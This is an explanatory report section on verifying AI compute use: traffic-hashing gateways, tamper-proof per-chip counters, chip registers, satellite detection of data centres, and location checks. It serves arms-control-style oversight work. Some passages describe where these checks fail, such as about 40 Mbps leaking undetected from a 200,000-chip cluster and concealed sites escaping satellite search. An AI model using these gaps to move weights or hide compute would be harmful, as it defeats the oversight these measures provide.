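For a compute total, the main limitation is that hashes of outside traffic don't measure the work done inside the cluster. An undeclared training run might exchange little data with the outside world until someone removes the finished model. The device is meant to make removing the model difficult, but it can't yet prevent it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, about 40 megabits per second could still leak undetected from a cluster of 200,000 chips. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take less than three days. They expect the leak to shrink a great deal if reruns can reproduce a model's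 output exactly.

Sensors on the connections between the chips would provide more direct evidence, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly. Baker and colleagues suggest recording a random sample of this internal traffic and comparing it with what the declared work should produce. They list both the sensors and the analysis among unsolved problems.

Nobody had built the gateway device when Cankaya and colleagues published the design in June 2026. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts. A version for actual use would also need testing by security specialists, and inspectors would have to make sure that no cable or radio link bypasses it.

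### Devices attached to the chips

A more ambitious proposal is to put a trusted counter beside every chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with one or more AI chips. All data to and from the chips pass through this processor. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign statements.

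The devices could add up their counts and sign a joint statement that, for example, training a certain model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. They could also certify that no one has ever trained a model above a threshold on a particular set of chips. The second statement addresses completeness because it covers everything those chips did.

A chip might also be able to show that a compute total is complete without a separate device. Baker and colleagues outline a design in which the chip signs a certificate for every piece of work, and protected start-up software keeps the developer from skipping or deleting any certificate. This would reveal whether a developer had run a benchmark ten times and published only one result, which ordinary hardware attestation does not.

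However, the security features of existing chips have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for protected computing and secure start-up. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By contrast, some versions of separate devices could be fitted to chips already in use.

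Estimates of when such devices could be ready are rough. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but wrote that several technical problems remained and that early models might have to compromise on security. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem.

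### Chips in undeclared sites

Measurements that balance perfectly at one data centre don't account for chips elsewhere. If a developer declares one site and trains a model at another, the meters, traffic hashes and signed counts at the first site will all be correct but won't cover the second. The verifier needs an independent figure for how many chips the developer has, just as an auditor of ballots or tax receipts needs an expected count.

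Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well outsiders can find such sites. They used data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the buildings housing just 15% of the total, but it had looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to their owners, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

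Satellite images work well for finding facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is conspicuous. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can have the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

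At 35% utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations in a year, just above California's threshold, and one with 1,000 could pass the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. The 10-megawatt limit applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

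A register that tracked new chips from the factory onward would reduce the need for such searches and give the verifier an expected count of all chips made after it began. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors would still have to find older chips or persuade their owners to declare them.

A register also needs checks that the chips are still at their recorded locations. Avellar and Grunewald rate two new methods as highly effective. One measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server. This works only when the chip is switched on and connected, so it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

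The other method is to ask the owner to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. If 2% of a site's chips have gone elsewhere, a request for 100 chips has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The inspector would have to pick the serial numbers from the manufacturer's or exporter's records, not from the site's own inventory.
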